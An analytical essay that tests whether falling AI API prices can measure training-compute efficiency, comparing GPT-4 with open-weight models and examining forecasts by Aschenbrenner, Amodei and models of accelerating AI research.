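The table uses GPQA Diamond scores and blended prices from Epoch AI. All the compute figures are estimates. For the four open-weight models, they are 6 × active parameters × training tokens, assuming 15 trillion tokens for both Llama models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the table uses a common outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

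| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens | Price compared with GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | | 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 33% or more | $0.89 | 42x lower | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2x less |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 50% | $3.50 | 11x lower | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x more |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 57% | $0.48 | 78x lower | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6x less |
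| Phi-4 (without its teacher) | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | 310x lower | 8.4 × 10²³ | 24x less |

In every row, the price fell much further than training compute. The square-root relation predicts the opposite, because it implies that a reduction in inference compute comes with a larger reduction in training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest counterexample to the premise that a fall in price reflects a similar fall in training compute. Its API price was about a tenth of GPT-4's, yet Meta used almost twice as much compute to train it. Assuming that training compute fell as much as price would give an estimate about 20 times too low. Assuming that price scales with the square root of training compute would give one about 200 times too low. An error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute is unlikely to change this conclusion. Even if OpenAI used twice as much compute as people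 think, Meta would have used only about 10% less.

Less arithmetic per token can't fully explain this price cut either. If it did, GPT-4 would have had 4.3 trillion active parameters, and its training compute would have been enough for only about 770 billion tokens. Even if all of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters were active, the Llama model would need only 4.4x less arithmetic per token. Much of the cut, and probably most of it, must have come from a smaller markup, newer chips and better serving software.

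### Where price does follow training compute

Among the four open-weight models, prices rose almost in proportion to training compute, which varied by a factor of 43. For each 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 cost 15 cents per million tokens, Llama 3 70B and Phi-4 cost 14 cents, and Llama 3.1 405B cost 10 cents.

The two rules of thumb for compute explain why. Dividing training compute by inference compute per token cancels the number of parameters:

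(6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

Developers trained all four models on 10 to 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio was similar for each. When models have similar amounts of training data, a given saving in inference compute comes with an equal saving in training compute. The premise fails when the number of training tokens changes, as it did when Meta went from 1 trillion tokens for its first small Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. We can't tell from a model's price how many tokens its developer used.

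The close match between three of the models is partly luck. DeepSeek set its own price, while the Llama prices are medians across hosts, and a mixture-of-experts model costs more to serve per active parameter than a dense model.

GPT-4's API price was $1.88 for each 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, 13 to 20 times as much as for the open-weight models. A price series that starts with GPT-4's launch includes this gap, which has little to do with training. From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, the price fell 11x a year, while the training compute it supposedly measures fell 2.7x a year. The annual factor for price was therefore about four times the factor for training compute.

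### How much compute a better score is worth

Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 all scored well above GPT-4. A developer that wanted only to match GPT-4's 33% could have trained a smaller model, so the table understates how much training compute that developer would have saved. To correct for this, we need to know how much extra compute a better model takes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate it. They put 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, with the following formula:

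expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This puts two models on the same scale even if they haven't been tested on the same benchmark. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5.

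They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the improvement from more compute with the same methods and data, and b is the quality of those methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three families: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared models within families because a developer trains the members of a family in much the same way. The average estimate of k was 0.168.

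We can use this to correct the table roughly. GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for Llama 3.1 405B, since both scored 87% on MMLU and they scored 53% and 50% respectively on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o is 0.17 above GPT-4 on the capability scale, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.7x in training compute (e^(0.17 ÷ 0.168)). By this estimate, Meta could have matched GPT-4 with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a saving of 1.5x. That is still much smaller than the elevenfold price cut, and the smaller model would also have been cheaper to run. The same correction increases DeepSeek-V3's saving from 6x to about 17x, or nearly 5x a year.

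### From 6x to 60x a year

Ho and colleagues used the formula mainly to estimate how fast training efficiency has improved. They left out distilled models, because those models' training compute doesn't include the teacher's, and calculated b for each remaining model that had advanced the frontier of capability. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

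The plausible range is 1x to 50x, largely because k is so uncertain. Each family provides only four models, and the results differ widely:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual fall in training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x–10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x–50x |

A lower k means that extra compute does less to improve a model, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1. They trusted that result less than the others but had no strong reason to exclude it.

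They also tried following the models that use their training compute best at each date (those with the highest b) instead of the most capable ones. This gave a faster rate of about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x. Both versions assume that k is the same for small and large training runs, so an improvement in methods saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year comes from fitting a line through the models on the frontier of training-compute efficiency between 2023 and 2025. Like a series of record-low prices, a series of record holders favours models that did well by luck or through tuning to the tests. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which can raise a score partly by using more inference compute. For many closed models, the training compute is a guess.

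If the training compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 16x a year, 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough by the end of 2024. At 60x a year, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have been enough. Phi-4 used at least six times the 1.4 × 10²³ figure, even without counting its teacher model's compute. If we adjust for Phi-4 exceeding GPT-4 in the same way as for the other models, its compute saving is about 11x a year. This offers little support for the faster rates, but it doesn't refute them, because we compared only five well-known models and others may have been more efficient.

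### The older estimate of about 3x a year

Most discussions of algorithmic progress start from a slower rate, estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). According to Tadepalli, they examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a fall of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

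They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it doesn't measure much of what customers want from a model, such as following instructions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. This range nearly matches the interval above, so it is probably the same estimate rather than independent support.

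The estimate has a statistical weakness because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to tell from historical data how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within families partly to avoid this problem. Parker Whitfill's analysis suggests that correcting for this problem could reduce the total progress found in the 2024 study by about a factor of 10. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the annual rate by a factor of only about 1.2.

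### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000x efficiency improvement that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. Hans Gundlach also led the price study behind the 3.2x estimate, but this paper is about training and uses no prices.

They began with small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimisation procedure and how the model represents each token's position. Most changes saved less than 2x. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them gave 21.7x, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x more efficient than the pre-2017 design. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about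 76x, far short of 22,000x.

The missing progress seemed to lie in improvements that matter more in larger training runs. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, relates tokens to one another through attention. In these experiments, a modern Transformer needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29x less to reach a harder one. Extending the two models' curves to the largest training budgets of each period suggests that the Transformer would need about 77x less compute for 2017 and hundreds of times less for 2023.

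For 2023, they divide the total as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| All other changes they included | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

On a log scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. The overall rate is about 2.1x a year, while a 22,000x gain over the same eleven years works out to 2.5x a year.

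This result is a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a compute-optimal training run at that size takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would therefore change the result a lot. The team also didn't test data quality, and they warn that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930x for the same study, presumably from a different version.

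If they are broadly right, we can't use a historical rate to work out how fast the training compute needed to match an existing Transformer is falling. They illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing compute budgets. The models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always about 2x more efficient than an ordinary Transformer with the same budget, which means no annual progress. The apparent yearly gain arises because developers are using more compute, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute.

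GPT-4 is already a large Transformer, so the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't help developers match it with less compute. That requires methods or data they didn't have in 2022. The rate of 2.7x a year is therefore a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model falls, even if it accurately describes 2012 to 2023.

### Better data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares training costs directly in one example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project trains a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

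The essay attributes 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning algorithms, 2.5x to software that makes better use of the chips, and 8x to better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses a carefully selected set of educational pages. These factors are rough guesses, but if they are right, better algorithms and data together reduced the training compute needed by 40x, or 1.7x a year.

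In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design and data in a small experiment. They replaced GPT-2 with OLMo-2, a 2024 model with a newer optimiser, normalisation and position encoding. They also replaced OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger 2025 collection whose developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Better data contributed more than better model design, although Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that all the work on models mattered little.

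A February 2026 essay from Epoch AI also suggests that most of the measured progress may come from data, and warns that changing some assumptions could alter existing estimates by nearly a factor of 10.

Prices reflect better training data only if the developer uses it to train a smaller model, rather than one of the same size on fewer tokens.

The direct estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Period | What stays fixed | Annual fall in training compute | Range |
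|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.1x | No interval |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | To 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | To 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 9x | 3x–40x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Capability level | 16x–60x | No central estimate |

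The faster rates come from studies of more recent models, so progress may have sped up. But those studies also measure capability with benchmarks rather than perplexity, and targeted data and post-training improve benchmark scores much more than they improve perplexity. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase is real acceleration.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Algorithmic progress can be catch-up progress, which makes an old capability cheaper to reproduce, or frontier progress, which lets the developer with the largest budget build a model better than any existing one. The price of GPT-4-level output can measure only catch-up progress, because other models had passed GPT-4's score before most of the price cuts.

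On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 a year. The rest came from increases in training compute, which has grown about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

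Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because a developer that is catching up can train on a stronger model's output and knows that the target is achievable. It can also tune its model to benchmarks on which the leading companies have already published scores.

But catch-up at a low level of capability can also be slower than progress at the frontier. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by 7.9x at an easy target and 29x at a harder one, so a test at the easy target would have missed most of its benefit. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's advantage at 10x to 50x in large training runs and notes that some methods give little benefit, or do harm, in small ones. A method that helps only above GPT-4's level would not lower the price of GPT-4-level output, even if it were important to the companies building the next model.

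Reasoning models are a recent example of frontier progress that such a price series leaves out. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report an estimate by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute. The change also made inference much more expensive. A model can score 33% on GPQA Diamond without long reasoning, so the cheapest GPT-4-level models didn't need the new method. At the frontier, training efficiency improved while the cost of an answer rose, contrary to the fourth premise.

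### Do the two rates agree?

The price-based estimate of inference progress is 3.2x a year, and the best-known estimate of training progress is 2.7x a year, often rounded to 3x. Tadepalli concludes from their closeness that the two kinds of measurement agree. If so, prices might be a usable guide to training efficiency.

The two estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The interval is 1.5x to 6.8x a year for inference and 1.8x to 6.3x for training, so the estimates would have seemed compatible even if their central figures had been much further apart. They are also compatible with the square-root relation, which implies 1.6x a year for inference, a rate within the inference interval. We can't tell from these data whether the two rates should be equal or one should be the square of the other.

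The training estimate ends in 2023 and holds perplexity fixed, whereas the inference estimate from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues covers 2024 and 2025 and holds scores on science questions fixed. The training estimates that include those years are 6x, 9x and 16x to 60x, and the first two have ranges wide enough to fit almost any result. Anyone comparing the inference rate with the MIRI figures would conclude that the two kinds of progress were completely different.

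Tadepalli recognises that raw prices fall partly because developers use distillation and overtraining, which take extra training compute but make inference cheaper. The 3.2x figure still includes this effect, though, because many open-weight models are distilled or overtrained.

Two similar rates can easily result from effects that cancel out. Suppose the square-root relation holds for models that minimise training compute, and everything else that makes inference cheaper adds further savings. These extra savings come from overtraining, distillation, lower precision, fuller batches, and designs such as multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of keys and values. Epoch AI estimates that multi-query attention has no benefit for training (1x). The table shows how large the extra savings would have to be to produce a rate of 3.2x a year.

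| Annual progress in training | Resulting progress in inference | Extra inference savings needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 1.4x | 2.2x |
| 2.7x | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| 6x | 2.4x | 1.3x |
| 9x | 3.0x | 1.1x |
| 16x | 4.0x | 0.8x (inference efficiency gets worse) |

None of the first four rows is implausible. Distillation, overtraining and better serving software could together provide the total extra saving of about 3x that the second row requires over the nineteen months of price data. Even the last row is possible if newer models use more tokens per answer. The same price trend is therefore consistent with training progress of either 2x or 16x a year.

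*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation accounts for most of the 3x yearly improvement in inference. As the largest models improve, their small distilled versions reach scores that used to require a bigger model. On this view, the match with the training rate is a coincidence, because training the large teacher models needn't take any less compute than before. The essay doesn't measure distillation's share, but prices have fallen faster at high benchmark scores, which is consistent with its argument.

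The best argument for a real link is the near-constant ratio of price to training compute among the four open-weight models. If developers always used the same number of training tokens, inference and training compute per model would fall at the same rate. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown by 2.5x a year on average. If a developer cut inference compute per token by 3.2x but used 2.5x as many training tokens, training compute would fall by only 1.3x. That average may not apply to small, cheap models, many of which already use very large datasets. Until someone measures inference and training compute for the same models at the same score, the agreement between 3.2x and 2.7x is weak evidence for the fourth premise, and Llama 3.1 405B is stronger evidence against it.

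## Which kind of efficiency a forecast needs

Prices are a poor guide to training efficiency, but many forecasts don't depend on it. If the price of a task falls 10x in a year while the provider's markup halves and computing gets 1.43x cheaper, the remaining 3.5x comes from inference efficiency.

A company deciding whether to use AI for the task needs only the 10x price drop, because it pays the posted price whatever the reason for the cut. A developer that wants to run as many copies of its model as possible on chips it already owns needs the 3.5x figure, because smaller markups and cheaper new chips don't increase how much work its existing chips can do. Someone forecasting how capable the next frontier model will be needs the rate of progress in training efficiency, which could be well above or below 3.5x.

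### Aschenbrenner's forecast of the next model

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts capability from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. He expected better algorithms to increase effective compute by about 3.2x a year, which comes to 100x (plausibly 10x to 1,000x) over the four years after GPT-4.

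To show how large algorithmic gains can be, he estimated the cost of solving about half the problems in the MATH benchmark. The cost fell in two steps, by a factor of nearly 1,000 in less than two years.

- Google's Minerva scored 50.3% by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. GPT-4 reached about the same score in early 2023, and Aschenbrenner put the saving at 20x.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 54.9%, with an input price 85x lower than GPT-4's and an output price 57x lower. Aschenbrenner counted this as 30x, in case Flash used more tokens.

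Multiplying the two steps gives 600x, so 1,000x is a generous rounding. The first step uses estimates instead of prices. It relies on a friend's guess that Minerva cost two to three times as much to run as GPT-4, and on an assumption about how much a provider saves by processing the question once for all 64 attempts. The second step uses real prices, so it includes changes in markups and hardware.

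Aschenbrenner warned that these gains in inference "may or may not correspond to training efficiency improvements", which are harder to work out from public data. He added that some of the savings come from work that helps only inference. He still thought the price cuts were relevant, because a method that reduces the number of parameters often saves compute in both training and inference.

He also compared launch prices. GPT-4's output cost $60 per million tokens, the same as GPT-3's had, although GPT-4 was far more capable and a larger training run normally produces a model that costs more to run. Using the square-root relation, he suggested that algorithms might account for about half the growth in effective compute between the two models, measured on a log scale. He called this calculation naive, partly because some training improvements don't reduce the number of parameters.

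He took the 3.2x a year in his forecast from studies of the compute needed to train image classifiers and language models, not from these prices. If he had extrapolated the 1,000x fall instead, he would have predicted a millionfold gain over four years rather than 100x. He also cited the continuing fall in inference costs as a sign that progress wasn't slowing, but this is weak support, because competition and distillation can keep prices falling while training efficiency stalls.

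Confusing the two rates would make a capability forecast too high. If training compute grows 5x a year and training efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x. Under the formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability then rises by 0.168 × ln 15, or 0.45 a year. Replacing the 3x with a price fall of 10x raises this to 0.66 a year. In under three years, the error would be as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

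### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei guessed that training a model of a given quality gets about 4x cheaper each year. He started from the figure of 1.68x a year that his former team at OpenAI published in 2020, and went higher because he thought progress had probably sped up and because he wanted to include engineering efficiency and better hardware, which the older figure left out. The 4x is therefore a guess about the dollar cost of training, and he didn't calculate it from API prices.

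The guess is close to the 3.9x a year that comes from combining the 2.7x estimate for language-model training with the 1.43x hardware trend.

Amodei used the 4x to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough in cost. Its American rivals were up to a year older, so the trend alone would make a model of the same quality 3x to 4x cheaper to train. He also judged V3 worse than those rivals, by the equivalent of about 2x in training cost, so a cost about 8x lower would have been normal. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the figure was $30 million, DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million was only 5.4x lower, which fits his conclusion that V3 was on trend at best. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost.

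This argument is about training and mostly uses a training rate, except where he remarks that an 8x reduction is less steep than the 10x price gap between GPT-4 and Sonnet. That gap can also include a smaller markup and savings that apply only to inference, so it is the wrong standard for training costs. The price gap works out to 6.3x a year, and at that rate V3 should have cost nearly 13x less than its rivals. DeepSeek would then wrongly appear to be far behind the trend.

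### How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

Price evidence is more useful for predicting how much work AI systems could do on existing chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers a large developer could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

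If inference efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of these workers, whether the saving comes from a smaller model, shorter answers or fuller batches. The price-based estimate of 3.2x a year from Gundlach and colleagues includes some gains from better serving software. Those gains make it a flawed measure of the computation a task requires, but a forecast of how many workers can run should include them because they let existing chips do more work.

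Raw prices are still the wrong input. Chan and colleagues write that the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand an automated research workforce 100-fold "over months or years", citing Epoch AI's price declines of 9x to 900x a year. At those rates, a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and about two years. They acknowledge that cheaper hardware explains part of the decline but don't mention markups. At 3.2x a year, the same increase would take about four years, with an interval of about 2.4 to 11 years. A 100-fold increase within months is plausible only if efficiency improves about as fast as the steepest raw price declines.

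*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate quantities. In its model, if training compute stays fixed, capability grows only as fast as training efficiency allows. Better inference efficiency helps indirectly, by providing more AI researchers who may find better training methods.

That link may be weak. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found low-cost improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, and returns diminished much faster than they do for spending on human labour. This result comes from a single run on one task. If the pattern holds more generally, a developer could run many more AI researchers without getting a more capable model much sooner.

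### Can AI research accelerate itself?

Tadepalli asks whether progress in AI could keep accelerating with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. In his model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute used on those tasks.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans slow down the rest. With capability gains alone, the developer spreads the same computing power over more tasks and has no more AI labour than before.

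The condition for efficiency is:

efficiency returns = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research input) > 1

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. The threshold is 1 because discoveries get harder to make, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Above 1, doubling research more than doubles the supply of AI labour, which is more than enough for the next doubling. Below 1, each round of progress provides less labour than the next one needs, and progress slows.

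Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at the leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4x a year (0.86 in logs). Efficiency therefore also has to improve by at least 2.4x a year. He estimates that rate by combining four sources:

| Source | What it measures | Annual gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference efficiency, from prices | 3.2x | 1/2 |
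| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training efficiency, language models | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training efficiency, image classifiers | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training efficiency, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1x | 1/6 |

The price-based estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one of the four that measures inference efficiency. The weighted average is 0.92 in logs, or 2.5x a year, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52.

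The capability returns are higher, at 3.45. He derives them from METR's measurements of how quickly AI systems have learned to complete longer tasks, after removing the part of that growth due to more training compute. Efficiency is therefore more likely than capability to keep progress from accelerating.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns against reading that share as a probability. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

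A result this close to the threshold depends on how he combines the sources. Converting the two language-model training rates with the square-root relation lowers the returns from 1.07 to 0.96. Using the price-based estimate alone raises them to 1.36.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. Its width averages the uncertainty within each source and doesn't account for disagreement between them. The lowest efficiency gain in his range is 1.5x a year, although one of the four sources gives 1.1x. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

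### Putting a raw price fall into the formula

If a forecaster ignores the corrections and uses a price fall of 10x a year as the rate of efficiency progress, the returns become ln(10) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.68. The table compares this with other choices.

| Rate used | Annual gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's average, with language-model training rates converted | 2.3x | 0.96 |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5x | 1.07 |
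| Price-based estimate, corrected for hardware | 3.2x | 1.36 |
| The same estimate before the hardware correction | 4.6x | 1.77 |
| Raw price fall | 10x | 2.68 |

With an exponent of 1.07, doubling research input makes AI about 2.1x more efficient, barely more than the 2x needed to sustain progress. With an exponent of 2.68, it makes AI 6.4x more efficient. The new estimate of 2.68 is above the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval.

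The simulations would change just as much. Even with the fastest growth in research input that he considers, the efficiency returns would be 2.0. The efficiency condition would therefore hold in every simulation, and progress would accelerate in the 85% of them where the capability condition also holds. Using the uncorrected price series would turn a result close to even into a strong prediction of runaway progress.

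Using the raw price rate would also change the policy advice. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent runaway progress could limit efficiency gains, and calculates that cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate. With the raw price rate, the required cut would be 63%.

Even the corrected 3.2x may be too fast for this kind of forecast. Self-sustaining acceleration needs continuing savings, but the 3.2x includes savings from overtraining, which soon reach a limit.

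### Adoption depends on the price itself

Efficiency affects adoption only if it changes what customers pay. A provider that keeps its savings as a wider margin, as Anthropic appears to have done, gives customers no new reason to buy. A provider can also make AI more attractive by cutting its margin, even if its technology hasn't improved. Adoption forecasts should therefore use the price per task, including markup, at the quality customers need.

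For forecasts several years out, the cause of the decline matters again. Suppose AI is 100x too expensive for some use, and prices have been falling 10x a year. If that trend continues, the wait is two years. But if markups have already shrunk as far as they can, only efficiency gains (3.2x a year) and cheaper hardware (1.43x a year) can still lower prices. Together they would lower prices 4.6x a year, and the wait would be three years.
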